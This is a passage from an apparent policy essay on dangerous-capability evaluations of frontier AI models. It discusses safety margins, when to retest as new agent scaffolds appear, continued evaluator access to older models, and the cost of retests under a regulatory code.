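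Newer models also limit the harm that an old one can add. With a margin of 4 and the doubling times used above, the best new models pass the dangerous level after 7.2 months, while the old one takes two years. If attackers can use the new models by then, they have little reason to build an elaborate scaffold for the old one. This argument is weaker if the developers of the new models keep the weights private and monitor their users well. The old open-weight model might then be the best one available without supervision, and its evaluation would matter long after newer models had surpassed it.

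### When to test again

A fixed date is easy to enforce, but it can't account for a major scaffold that appears the day after a test. The Code lets developers choose what triggers lighter tests, for instance time, inference compute or access to tools. A new scaffold could also be a trigger.

New scaffolds appear too often for evaluators to test each one fully. An evaluator could first run each widely used new scaffold on a small set of tasks near the limit of the model's ability, then run a full test if the scaffold extended the horizon by a factor of more than, say, 1.5. This check has to use the same model as the original evaluation, since Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench but not Opus 4.1. HAL's team also set a trigger in advance. They planned to open a private test set based on different papers once an agent passed 80%, and did so after Opus 4.5 passed that level.

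Keeping old models available for retesting would also let evaluators measure how quickly scaffolds alone extend a fixed model's horizon. They would run the same model in each year's best scaffold, with the same budget. The example had to assume a doubling time of 12 months for this growth. These tests would be useful even after a developer withdraws a model, when better scaffolds for it no longer pose a danger as long as its weights stay secure. The developer could keep the weights and run the tests itself, or give a trusted evaluator access to them.

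Evaluators with continuing access could also notice changes that outsiders miss, such as a better internal scaffold. OpenAI announced in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. They will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the arrangement doesn't guarantee new capability tests. But such access might let an evaluator check assurances that METR had to take on trust in 2025. For models on the market, the Code already requires developers to give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement doesn't apply if the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed.

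### The cost of margins and retests

Critics object that wide margins and routine retests are burdensome. A developer that insists on the full margin of 12.7 has to add safeguards to a model or hold it back about 13 months before steady progress would make it dangerous. Retests take up the time of a small number of specialists, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a tight schedule can make the tests worse. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission on the draft Code in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that it is "not risk-based" to ask for a report every six months on whether a developer's framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. The final Code asks for that review only every 12 months, or sooner if there is a reason, but keeps six-monthly updates for the most capable models.

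The objection is strongest for biology, where a good test may require a laboratory trial with many participants. It is weaker for tasks that a computer can grade. Running Opus 4.5 on all of CORE-Bench Hard with the better scaffold cost $87, far less than training the model cost. Staff time costs more, but METR completed its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in about two weeks.

Developers can also reduce the margin they need by testing more often. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and steady progress, a developer needs a 1.8-fold margin if it tests every three months, 3.2-fold if it tests every six months, and 10-fold if it tests once a year. A company with quick automated tests can therefore release models closer to the dangerous level than one that depends on slow laboratory trials. Once a model has passed a threshold and has the required safeguards, evaluators can stop testing whether it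 is below that threshold and test whether the safeguards work instead.
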